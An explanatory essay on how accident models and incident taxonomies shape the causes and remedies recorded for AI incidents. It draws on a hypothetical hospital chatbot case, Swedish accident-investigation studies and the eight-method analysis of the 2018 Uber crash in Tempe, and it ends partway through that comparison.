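# How the choice of analytic framework shapes the lessons drawn from AI incidents

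## How AI incidents are recorded and what a framework does to the record

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or, under some definitions, near harm. Journalists, companies, regulators and volunteers record these events, and researchers gather the accounts into incident databases, where people can search and count them. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, opened to the public in 2020. Several of its editors say its goal is to make similar incidents less likely (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents, pooled from this database and two other collections.

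Whether a record helps with that depends a good deal on the cause its writer recorded. In an invented case, a hospital gives its ward staff a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A nurse asks for the dose of a painkiller for a child of 20 kilograms, the chatbot gives the adult dose, the nurse follows it, and the child spends two days in intensive care. Three analysts write the event up. One records "model error" because the chatbot produced a wrong number, and concludes that its supplier should retrain or restrict it. Another records "human over-reliance" because the nurse did not look the dose up in the hospital's own tables, and concludes that the hospital should train its staff to check. The third records "no approval process" because nobody had to test the chatbot before the wards began using it, and concludes that the hospital should set up a committee to do so. All three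 entries are true, but each would lead the hospital to spend its money differently.

Each analyst has named a contributing factor, which is a condition or action that helped produce the event, not necessarily alone. An analyst who calls one of these factors the root cause also claims that the event originated there and the analysis can stop. If the hospital publishes an account of what happened, why, and what it will change, that account is a postmortem.

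The analysts may differ because they use different taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories for sorting incidents, causes or harms. A form that lists only "equipment" and "staff" as causes has no category for a missing committee. The analysts may also hold different accident models. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, uses that term for the assumptions, beliefs and facts about accidents that people use to explain a particular one. "Framework" covers taxonomies, accident models and anything else that structures an analysis, including investigation methods and report forms.

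### Three families of accident model

Safety researchers developed accident models through work on factories, aircraft and nuclear plants, before chatbots existed. *Accident Analysis Models and Methods* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) sorts these models into three families.

The oldest family of methods treats an accident as the end of a chain of events. Heinrich's domino model, from the 1930s, has five dominoes: a person's social background, a personal fault such as forgetfulness, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Removing one prevents the injury. An analyst using this approach works backwards from the sick child, through the dose and the nurse's trust in the screen, to the wrong number, and then recommends breaking the chain at one of those links. Underwood and Waterson judge that such methods work well for broken parts and for human actions in fairly simple systems.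 They work less well for management and organisation, partly because a tight budget or a habit of cutting corners is hard to represent as an event with a time and a place.

The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason put forward in 1990, replaces the chain with layers of defence. Each slice is a safeguard and each hole a weakness in it. The holes open, close and shift, and an accident happens when they line up. Analysts who use the model look for active failures, which are the slips and violations of people at the front line, and for latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which can lie dormant for a long time. At the hospital, the slices might be a dose limit in the software, the nurse's check and a pharmacist's review. A rushed purchase would be a latent condition that left holes in more than one of them. The obvious remedy is to repair a safeguard or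 add another. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025), written for radiotherapy departments, describes two problems with adding safeguards. When a second one catches an error, staff rarely notice that the first has failed, and the same time pressure can defeat both.

Systemic models do not assume that something must have broken. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators, managers, operators and software each have to keep the level below them within safe limits, and each needs reports from below to know whether it is succeeding. This control requires a goal, the power to act, an accurate picture of the system and some means of observing it. In the hospital, the managers may have believed that nurses looked up every dose, while the nurses believed that the managers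 had tested the chatbot. No ward had ever reported a wrong answer to the supplier, so the supplier believed that the chatbot worked. Everyone acted sensibly given what they knew. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this argument to AI. They argue that a system can do harm even when its model scores well on tests of accuracy or bias and every other component meets its specification. Underwood and Waterson cite studies in which systemic methods took more resources and expertise, and in 2013 they found that few practitioners had adopted them.

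The Swiss cheese model and the systemic models differ less than their names suggest. Wong and Pawlicki group the Swiss cheese model with the domino model because both describe an accident as a linear sequence. But Underwood and Waterson point out that Reason's later version of the Swiss cheese model allows for accidents that arise from latent conditions alone, and they call its remaining difference from the systemic models subtle.

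### Four points at which a framework affects the record

The choice of framework matters before anyone asks about causes, because someone first has to decide what counts as an incident. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), if a pharmacist happens to see the order and stops it before the child receives the dose, the event is near harm and qualifies. If a limit built into the software blocks the dose, the event usually does not qualify, since the safeguard worked. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires actual harm for an incident and classes an event that could plausibly lead to harm as a "hazard". The pharmacist's catch is therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database but at most a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

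Such rules exclude a lot. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the AI Incident Database opened, its review queue held a backlog of "issues" that did not meet its criteria. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and incident reporting laws have since added narrower definitions.

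For each incident, an editor of the AI Incident Database enters a title, a date, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties, the systems involved and a description of about 500 characters. The hospital, the supplier and the chatbot each have a field, but the missing committee can go only in the description, if there is room. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares repositories by whether they require facts about how an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, came to fail. Neither the OECD monitor nor the tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explicitly requires them, though a record's prose may contain them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases hold only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered, so if nobody discloses that the hospital had no committee, the databases will omit it whatever fields they have.

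Analysts then decide which of the facts to call causes. Leveson gives a real counterpart to the three hospital analysts. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and had then typed "R" into the flight computer. "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes those two events. Leveson lists seven ways to link them:

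- the captain entered the beacon without the usual verification by the other pilot;
- the pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path;
- the approach chart and the flight computer used different identifiers for Rozo;
- the computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline had not trained its crews on duplicate identifiers;
- the company that made the charts had not told airlines about the differences;
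- no worldwide standard governed electronic navigation databases.

All seven are plausible, and each explains the whole sequence. Picking one also means picking the cause, and Leveson remarks that the choice may reveal more about the person making it than about the crash.

She is equally sceptical of root causes. An analyst can always add an earlier event to a chain, so the "root" depends on the analyst's rule, stated or not, for when to stop asking why. An analyst who aims to assign blame tends to stop at the first person who can be blamed. Handbooks define a root cause as the factor that, "if corrected, would prevent recurrence of the accident", but Hollnagel and Speziali point out that the same harm can usually come about in other ways. Even if the hospital set up its committee and the committee approved a better chatbot, a tired nurse could still misread a correct answer.

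It is harder to say how much a change of method changes the list of factors. Wong and Pawlicki use several techniques to analyse one radiotherapy incident, in which a patient received radiation 10 centimetres from the intended place. Root cause analysis, in the version used by American veterans' hospitals, centres on a mistaken entry in the records and a busy treatment schedule, with flawed procedures underlying them. The London Protocol, which builds on the Swiss cheese model and supplies a checklist of organisational conditions, adds financial constraints. AcciMap, a systemic technique that arranges factors by level of management, adds a confusing data sheet and an under-resourced procedure. All three identify factors beyond the actions of front-line staff, and their lists overlap. But Wong and Pawlicki invented some of the details and abbreviated each analysis to highlight its distinctive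 features, so the exercise illustrates the techniques but cannot establish how much their findings differ.

An analyst who sees an incident as a chain of events will want to break the chain or add a safeguard, while one who takes a systemic view is more likely to favor simplifying the system or making unsafe conditions visible. Existing lists of remedies also affect how responses are classified. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) drew on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and added four categories and nine subcategories to an existing taxonomy of remedies, to cover responses that had no place of their own in it. Still, the cause that investigators identify does not always determine the remedy. A hospital that accepts all three diagnoses may well pay for staff training because it is cheap. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, describe fixing what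 you find as an ideal and note that cognitive and political biases lead investigators away from it.

### Partial accounts, random disagreement and bias

The three hospital entries are partial accounts. Each leaves something out but none is mistaken, so a reader who has all three knows more than a reader who has one. Random disagreement occurs when two analysts with the same form and the same facts tick different boxes because one of them was tired or read a sentence differently. These errors follow no pattern, whereas bias is an error that goes in the same direction in analysis after analysis. Bias can come from a form with no box for management, or from hindsight, which makes an outcome look more foreseeable than it was.

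The difference matters most when people count incidents. Suppose a missing approval process contributed to half of all hospital chatbot incidents. One group of analysts mislabels one case in five at random, whether or not the factor was present. A second group never records the factor falsely, but its form has no box for it, and its analysts miss it in two of every five cases where it was present. On average, the first group will report 50% and the second 30%. The table gives the range in which about 19 out of 20 samples would fall.

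| Incidents analysed | Random slips | Factor overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40–60% | 21–39% |
| 10,000 | 49–51% | 29–31% |

With a hundred times as many incidents, the group with random slips gets very close to the true figure, while the group with the poor form gets one that looks just as exact but is 20 points too low.

Random slips cancel out here only because the factor is present in half the cases, so false entries and omissions balance. If it were present in only a tenth, the same slips would omit 2 percentage points of real cases and add 18 points of false ones, and the recorded share would settle at 26%.

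Agreement between analysts does not protect against bias either. Hollnagel and Speziali distinguish reliability, whether a method gives the same result when someone applies it again, from validity, whether the result is right. Analysts who all overlook the committee will agree with each other, but that does not make their result valid. Some biases are deliberate. The procedure in *Whose Risks Count?* keeps records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. This choice is defensible, but it raises the count. Under-reporting lowers it, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

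A partial account of an incident does little harm if another analyst supplies what it omits. But if most accounts omit the same thing, combining them gives a biased result, even though each entry is true.

### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that the choice of framework changes the lessons people draw from AI incidents enough to alter what gets fixed. An invented hospital example cannot establish this, because whoever writes it decides whether the analysts disagree.

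The main opposing view is that frameworks differ in focus but their findings can be combined. According to *Accident Sequence Models* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, Jean Surry reviewed five groups of accident models in 1969 and concluded that none was incompatible with any other. Each stressed different aspects, so she combined them into one model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues take a similar view of AI taxonomies in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). They argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because legal obligations depend on them, but that taxonomies answer different questions and a database can use several at once.

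A framework assembled from several others so as to leave nothing out can still favour one kind of lesson. In 1973 a Swedish committee launched a model nearly identical to Surry's synthesis as a universal tool that combined behavioural, epidemiological and systems approaches. A research team in Malmö tried it on 60 randomly chosen workplace accidents that they had already investigated thoroughly. The model led analysts to take the danger as given and ask how the worker had behaved towards it. The resulting preventive measures therefore concerned people more than equipment or surroundings, even where only management could have removed the danger. This was a single evaluation of a single model, and the team went on to propose an improved version with added questions about where the danger came from. Their revision is slight evidence that gaps in a combined framework can be filled once someone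 notices them.

Findings from different analyses can also be combined only if someone collects them. Hollnagel and Speziali observe that people very seldom investigate the same accident in more than one way, and that when they do, there is no independent standard for judging whose findings are right. The useful evidence therefore comes from the few cases where several analysts or methods have examined the same events. If different frameworks produce complementary findings, those findings should combine into one longer list, and people who read the whole list should want much the same repairs. If analysts with the same facts recommend different repairs, that supports the claim that the choice of framework shapes the lessons. The problem is more serious if their omissions are biased in one direction.

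## Eight accident investigation manuals and the tests of rival methods

Erik Hollnagel, who co-wrote the Swedish regulator's survey of investigation methods, uses the phrase "what you look for is what you find" to describe how accident models affect investigators. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) traces that effect through eight accident investigation manuals. A manual can contain an accident model without using the word "model", because its author has had to decide which conditions investigators should ask about and how those conditions could lead to an accident.

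In each manual, the researchers examined the mechanism (how factors combine to cause or prevent an accident), the scope (which kinds of factor an investigator considers) and the activities that make up an investigation. All eight manuals used complex linear models, and they generally covered the same kinds of factor: people, technology, organisation and information.

Heinrich's dominoes form a single chain, whereas a complex linear model has several chains that combine. Some may start years earlier, with latent conditions created by managers' decisions, but each still runs one way, from something that went wrong to its effects. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) call the manuals' approach to investigation broad in *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then?"), a later report from the same research programme. The investigator first asks what chance people had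 of acting correctly in the situation, then works out how the conditions around them arose, for example through decisions higher in the organisation.

### From the manual to the remedy

Suppose the investigator at the invented hospital, where a chatbot gave an adult dose for a child, has a manual of this kind. The investigator plans the interviews around the four headings, asking the nurse about checking the dose, the supplier about the wrong number, the managers about the purchase and the ward about its written instructions. The investigator then reports as causes whatever the answers describe as missing or wrong: no check, a wrong number, no approval process and a vague instruction.

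An investigator using a linear model looks for things that went wrong. The nurses and the managers each made reasonable assumptions about the other's checks, so the investigator is less likely to ask about those assumptions and then unintentionally leaves the mismatch out of the report.

The next step is "what you find is what you fix". Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel found that the causes an investigation identified typically became specific problems to fix. The hospital responds to the missing check with a training course, to the wrong number with a complaint to the supplier, to the missing approval with a committee, and to the vague instruction with a new paragraph. Each task gets an owner and a date, but nobody is assigned to find out what the managers and nurses assume about each other.

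Eight manuals cannot prove all of this. They show what organisations want investigators to look for, but an experienced investigator may ask many questions that no manual lists. All eight also share one type of model, so testing whether the model changes the findings would require a comparison with investigations that started from a different type.

Finished reports provide slightly more direct evidence. *Mental causal models of incidents communicated in licensee event reports* (2003) found that some incident reports from a process industry gave a single cause and others a branching tree of causes, and that different models went with different recommendations. This association doesn't show that the model shaped the recommendations, since a complicated incident may call for both a tree and a more elaborate remedy. In *Accident investigation*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Andersson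 and Luoma found that investigations using a specific method had identified more causes, including more underlying ones, though some investigations without any method had also found underlying causes. Because the investigations also differed in purpose, focus and scope, Andersson and Luoma did not say whether the method made the difference.

Investigators may rarely choose a method deliberately. Strömgren and Bergqvist, who evaluated nine investigation methods, cite studies in which authorities and companies rarely used an established one. Their impression was that people who do use a method usually pick it without reflection or argument.

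### Why remedies do not simply follow from causes

Lundberg and colleagues tested the second principle, at least as investigators see it, in their 2010 interview study, where they describe fixing what you find as an ideal. They interviewed 22 Swedish investigators, six from health care and the others from road, rail and sea transport, nuclear power or workplace safety. The investigators believed that they worked towards the ideal, but they described many obstacles to it.

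Some obstacles arose before investigators had identified any remedy. They ran short of time and money, and had trouble reaching everyone involved, particularly people outside their own company. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made their actions harder to examine. Other obstacles arose later. In some organisations, someone other than the investigator decided which recommendations to carry out. Investigators favoured measures that their own organisation could take and remedies that were easy to understand and known to work. Some said that cost did not influence their choices, while others admitted that it did and that they sometimes accepted a cheaper measure while waiting for a better one. An investigation could also end up supporting a repair that the organisation had already planned.

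Investigators also differed in when they ended an investigation. Lundberg and colleagues heard of some who stopped once they had ticked off all the facts, described the chain of events, gone three steps up from the event, or come up with about five fixes. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which someone could see a practical remedy.

That stopping rule partly reverses the principle. If an investigator stops at the causes that the organisation knows how to fix, what it can fix determines what the investigator finds. This may be sensible for a single hospital, since staff cannot act on a cause that has no remedy. It is a bigger problem for anyone who later counts causes across hundreds of reports. Causes that are hard to fix will look rare, and their low counts will then seem to justify leaving them alone.

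No investigator named a poor method as an obstacle. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that better methods, though generally a good thing, would probably not remove most of the obstacles investigators did name. They warned against believing in "the rationality – but not the sensibility" of the process. In *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) likewise point out that the pressures of everyday work affect investigations even in air traffic services, where safety records are generally excellent and methods advanced.

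Interviews of this kind can show that a constraint exists, but not how often it changes a recommendation or by how much. The 2012 report by Lundberg and colleagues does suggest a plausible way for bias to enter late in the process. Recipients resisted recommendations because of cost, because they did not want to follow the rules, because they demanded stronger justification, or because safety mattered little to them. If certain kinds of remedy are always rejected, even an investigation that weighed every kind of factor fairly can lead to lopsided repairs. The manuals gave investigators strong support for analysis and report writing, but weaker and more varied support for designing, introducing and following up remedies.

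### One death and three investigations

A better test has different investigators examine the same accident. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) describes a rare opportunity for such a test, which arose from a death at a Swedish university hospital in October 2010. The patient was recovering from heart valve surgery with a temporary pacemaker. When the surgical intensive care unit ran short of beds one evening, doctors moved the patient to the cardiac intensive care unit as a "satellite patient", meaning that the cardiac unit's nurses gave the care while the surgical unit's doctors kept medical responsibility. During the night a nurse found the patient lifeless.

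The hospital investigated first. Five staff members, four of them from the department where the patient died, worked for four months and wrote 14 pages. The National Board of Health and Welfare, then the regulator, took 24 months to judge whether the hospital had met its legal duties. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which investigates serious accidents in aviation, shipping, rail and other fields, took 33 months and wrote 81 pages. Wrigstad and colleagues expected that bodies with such different roles might construct different causes and recommend different changes.

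They coded each cause by how long before the death it occurred and by its level in the organisation. The regulator contributed no separate list because its task was to review the hospital's investigation. The other two lists were nearly the same.

| Cause | Hospital | Accident Investigation Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Failed handover between staff | Yes | Yes |
| No proper arrangement for satellite patients | Yes | Yes |
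| Staff's use and knowledge of the heart monitor | Yes | Yes |
| Too few nurses on the night shift | Yes | Not listed |
| Staff's practical ability to watch the patient | Not listed | Yes |

Every cause on both lists arose inside the hospital, in the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. The accident authority put in much more effort but looked no further back. Its report did contain evidence that could have supported a wider search. The unit had recorded 17 adverse events involving cardiac monitoring between 2006 and 2012, and the monitor's manual was 366 pages long. Staff remembered no alarms, but the manufacturer's files showed that someone had silenced four red alarms from the control centre. Wrigstad and colleagues think these facts should have led the investigators to ask how people and the machine worked together. The investigators instead accepted the manufacturer's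 finding that the equipment had no fault and concentrated on staff and management.

The reports treated the bed shortage similarly. All of them described it or the pressure it caused, but none examined why such shortages kept occurring in Swedish hospitals, or why moving the patient had seemed the best option to the doctors that evening.

The hospital and the accident authority found almost the same causes but proposed different remedies. The hospital proposed changes to working procedures and staff behaviour. The authority recommended that the regulator ensure the hospital introduced and followed a safety management system. Much of the difference is due to Swedish law, which allows the authority to address recommendations only to regulators, so it could hardly have proposed a new checklist directly to the ward.

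The three reports are not independent confirmations, because the hospital's report is a main source for any later official investigation of this kind, and the regulator's whole task was to judge it. The coding also involved judgement. Wrigstad and colleagues classed the shortage of nurses as a local cause because no investigator discussed it as a general problem, although they describe it as well known in Swedish health care. The ward had its normal night staffing. The researchers also started from the view that investigators choose causes rather than discover them, which makes it easier to attribute any narrow list to a shared way of thinking.

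Other studies found similar patterns. In two earlier studies, one covering 20 years of the regulator's work, Wrigstad and colleagues found that Swedish hospitals and their regulator mostly identified causes close to the event. *Learning from accident investigations* (2010) covers all the railway accident reports that the national boards of Sweden, Norway and Denmark issued in 2008 and 2009. Most of the causes in those reports were technical malfunctions or human actions, and fewer concerned organisations or regulation. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, attribute this sort of emphasis largely to arbitrary stopping rules, which leave room for an investigator's assumptions about how accidents happen. Interviews for the railway comparison suggested that a board's mandate also mattered, because a broader one gave it more scope to examine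 an accident from several perspectives.

It is hard to tell whether this is bias, because nobody has an independent list of the true causes of the death in 2010. Nearby causes may dominate partly because the evidence for them is better. An investigator can establish from interviews that a nurse handed over a patient with a scribbled note, but the effect of national bed policy on one ward on one night is much harder to prove. That difficulty does not excuse the investigators for leaving out the recurring bed shortages, because they never looked into them.

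### Three methods applied to one accident

Different Swedish investigators used nearly the same accident model. Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that all three reports assumed a linear chain of events that began with a human root cause. Other researchers vary the model by applying several methods to one accident.

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) applies three methods to a 2008 flood in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge that killed six students and their teacher on a guided walk. The methods are AcciMap, a systemic technique; STAMP, which is built on Leveson's idea of safety as control; and the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). HFACS turns the Swiss cheese model into a fixed set of categories at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation.

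All three methods led beyond the instructor to the organisation that ran the trip, but the results differed significantly. HFACS had no level above the organisation, so the part that government and regulators played had no natural place in it, whereas the other two methods could accommodate it. AcciMap had levels but no fixed categories within them, which left much to the analyst's judgement. Salmon and colleagues recommended using AcciMap with a set of failure types added at each level.

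Underwood and Waterson found less of a gap in 2014, when they analysed the Grayrigg derailment, in which a faulty set of points derailed a passenger train in the north of England in 2007 and one passenger died. They compared AcciMap and STAMP with the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation model, which is based on the Swiss cheese model. They judged that all three applied systems thinking, though the theory was clearer in STAMP and the findings were more concise in the other two. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still a workable basis for accident analysis.

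The two studies do not really contradict each other. HFACS and the Australian model are both based on the Swiss cheese model, but HFACS adds a closed list of categories. This list limited the analysis of the gorge accident more than the underlying model did. The forms used by AI incident databases can narrow an analysis in the same way, even if the theory behind them is broad.

In both studies a single research team applied every method, which complicates the comparison. A team that finds a regulatory failure with AcciMap will remember it when applying STAMP, so the methods may look more alike than they would if separate teams had applied them. The team may also know one method better than another, which would make the methods look less alike. Both teams also worked from documents that official investigators had already written. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies*,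 a review of studies in this field, includes a larger exercise with the same limitation. Researchers applied AcciMap to 100 reports from five Australian construction companies, which had used a different method for the original investigations. A systemic method can reorganize the information in such reports and make gaps easier to see, but it cannot recover information that the original investigators never sought. Comparisons of this kind therefore probably understate what a method would do if people used it from the first interview.

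None of these studies shows what organisations would have repaired. Researchers compared diagrams and lists of factors years after the accident, and no manager had to choose between them with a limited budget. A later study applied eight methods to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. This allows a wider comparison of methods, but it still does not test which repairs an organisation would make.

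### The same method in different hands

Two analysts can also disagree while using the same method, because they may start out suspecting different causes. For *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues (2010) sent questionnaires to 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. The investigators differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents.

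Researchers have measured such disagreement most often with HFACS, because its fixed categories make it easy to check whether two people have chosen the same one. For Li and Harris's (2006) *Pilot Error and Its Relationship with Higher Organizational Levels*, two analysts independently coded 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. They agreed in 72% to 96% of cases, depending on the category. Their scores on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was good in most categories, but in the weakest it was well below what one would want before comparing small differences between counts.

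Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, obtained much worse results with a version that the Australian Defence Force had adapted. They ran three studies at an air traffic control unit. In the first, many people coded the same two incident reports. In the second, one person recoded a large set of reports that others had already coded. In the third, four people recoded reports they had coded months earlier. Agreement was low in all three, both for the detailed descriptors and for the broad categories above them. Neither a change of method nor a change of analyst can explain the low agreement in the third study, because the same people used the same system both times.

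Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, take a more favourable view, having found acceptable agreement in most of the 14 papers they reviewed. Agreement was better when analysts had more training and when they kept closer to the original categories. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS, so they have an interest in the answer, but their finding about the original categories fits the Australian result, which came from a modified version. These results suggest that trained people can apply the original categories fairly consistently, but that any adaptation needs its own test.

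These figures make comparisons between methods harder to interpret. If one analyst uses HFACS on the gorge accident and another uses AcciMap, their lists might differ by four factors. But if two HFACS analysts would have differed by three anyway, the choice of method explains very little of that difference. To separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, researchers would need several analysts for each method, all with the same evidence and similar training. One finding in the study of the gorge accident doesn't depend on the analyst. HFACS visibly lacks a level in its structure, so anyone who uses the published categories will face the same gap. Claims that one method "found more" than another deserve more suspicion, because a patient analyst can produce a long list with almost any method.

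Training analysts in the same method can reduce disagreement between them, but it can also teach them to overlook the same causes. The two official lists from the Swedish hospital had three causes in common, and neither included any from outside the hospital.

### Whether the methods complement one another

These differences would matter less if investigators combined several methods. In *It's time to step it up*, Wiig, Braithwaite and Clay-Williams (2020) similarly propose that health care investigators apply several established accident theories. They see a good deal of room for improvement in current practice.

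The hospital death gives this reply some support. The two lists together contain five causes instead of four, and the causes are compatible. A hospital could hire another night nurse and also make it easier for staff to watch the patients. In the gorge accident, an AcciMap can add the regulatory level that HFACS lacks, and a set of failure types makes the AcciMap more consistent. The modified method that Salmon and colleagues recommended also supports combining methods.

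But a third or a tenth investigation of the hospital death would have added little if every investigation had started from the same linear chain and the same hospital report. Hollnagel and Speziali raise another difficulty, because they characterised methods by the kind of system each one suits. On that view, a method made for simple systems gives a worse account of a complicated one, and averaging it with a better account would not improve on the better one.

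Experience will not necessarily eliminate the poorer methods either. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that major accidents have shown safety models to be wrong, but often only until someone explained the accident in a way that fitted the existing model. A hospital can go on indefinitely attributing every death to staff who broke a procedure, because it can almost always find a procedure that someone broke.

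Some findings also conflict. All three Swedish reports treated variation in how staff worked as a threat, and the natural remedy was more formal procedures and closer control. Wrigstad and colleagues see the same variation as a resource, because staff improvise to cope when there are too few beds. They want investigators to ask whether staff have enough freedom to adapt, though they also allow that such coping can hide how fragile a system has become. Some remedies from the two accounts are compatible, such as introducing a handover checklist and looking for more beds. But a hospital that holds staff strictly to the transfer routine can't also leave them free to depart from it on a crowded night, so it has to decide which account of the death to act on.

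## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, analysed with eight methods

Most comparisons of accident methods cover two or three at a time. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applies eight to a single crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The eight analyses used early accounts of the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, completed its investigation in November 2019. Readers can therefore use the case to compare the methods with each other and the early evidence with the later evidence.

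### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road, take over in an emergency and note unusual events on a tablet. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes when Herzberg began to push a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

The reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) starts 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar first detected Herzberg and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the system repeatedly switched its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", a category for unknown objects. At each switch it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was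 moving across the road. It treated her as stationary, or predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

The software calculated that Herzberg was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause in such emergencies, to prevent violent braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to act. When the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

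Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, physically tested the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

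Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each test car.

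### Eight analyses of the same crash

Stanton and colleagues wanted to find a method for investigating road collisions in Britain. Stanton (2019) had written a guide with the same title as their paper for the RAC Foundation, a British transport charity that was running a government-funded trial of such investigations. The team relied on a short preliminary NTSB report and news stories for the facts of the crash.

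Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) is the simplest of the eight methods. An analyst gives each person or machine a row, places events along a time axis and draws arrows where one event affected another. The analyst then works backwards from the end to check for gaps, and marks safety problems with triangles. The team's chart begins at 9.14 pm, when Vasquez took the car out of the garage. It includes the 204 times she looked down, by the police's count, and ends after the collision, when she braked and called for help. STEP has no place for decisions by managers or regulators, so the only sign of Uber's management in the chart is that engineers had already disabled the Volvo's braking.

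Fault tree analysis starts from the accident, called the top event, and divides it into the conditions that produced it. An OR gate means that any one of the conditions below it is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. Analysts who are imagining future accidents need both. Since this accident had already happened, the team used only AND gates, and the top of their tree amounts to this:

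crash = Herzberg crosses there AND emergency braking fails AND the operator intervenes too late

The team then traced each condition to its own causes. They attributed the late intervention to the phone, the duty to monitor the display in the centre of the car and the lack of a warning. They attributed the use of the phone to eight-hour shifts, repetitive work, being alone and too much trust in the automation.

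Read strictly, a tree built only from AND gates implies that every factor in it was necessary. On that reading, either lighting the small sign that told pedestrians to use the crosswalk or having a second person in the car would have prevented the crash, and both claims are counterfactual. Stanton and colleagues are more cautious in their text, writing that such combinations "probably" explain what people did. But their diagram uses the same gate for a guess about a road sign as for the disabled brakes, whose effect Volvo and Thatcham later tested.

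A Bow-Tie diagram has a hazardous event at its centre, with threats on the left and consequences on the right. The analyst places defences between each threat and the event, and recovery measures between the event and its consequences. The team chose "failure to detect pedestrian" as the central event. Their six threats were the pedestrian's intoxication, her choice of crossing point, the disabled Volvo system, the unlit street, the operator's intermittent scanning of the road and the show on her phone. None of the defences had worked. An analyst reading this diagram would naturally look for ways to repair each defence, but the method does not prompt them to ask why Arizona had allowed the tests on such easy terms.

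HFACS, with its fixed categories, produced a table of 12 failures: three unsafe acts, six preconditions, two supervisory failures and one organisational failure. These categories can make a human decision look like a technical condition. Engineers at Uber decided to disable the Volvo's braking, but the table lists that decision under "technological environment", next to the software's misclassification of the pedestrian. The analysis does criticise Uber elsewhere for failing to identify risky behaviour by its engineers and drivers. As with the gorge accident, HFACS had no level for government.

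The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assumes that people and machines always vary in how they do things. An analyst lists the functions a system must carry out, describes how each can vary and looks for combinations of ordinary variation that cause harm. The team listed 13 functions, such as checking the road for traffic and controlling the car in an emergency, and judged that seven had not worked as safe operation required. They found the variation in what the pedestrian, the car and the operator did. Their analysis reads much like a list of failures, although FRAM is meant to explain how normal work can go wrong.

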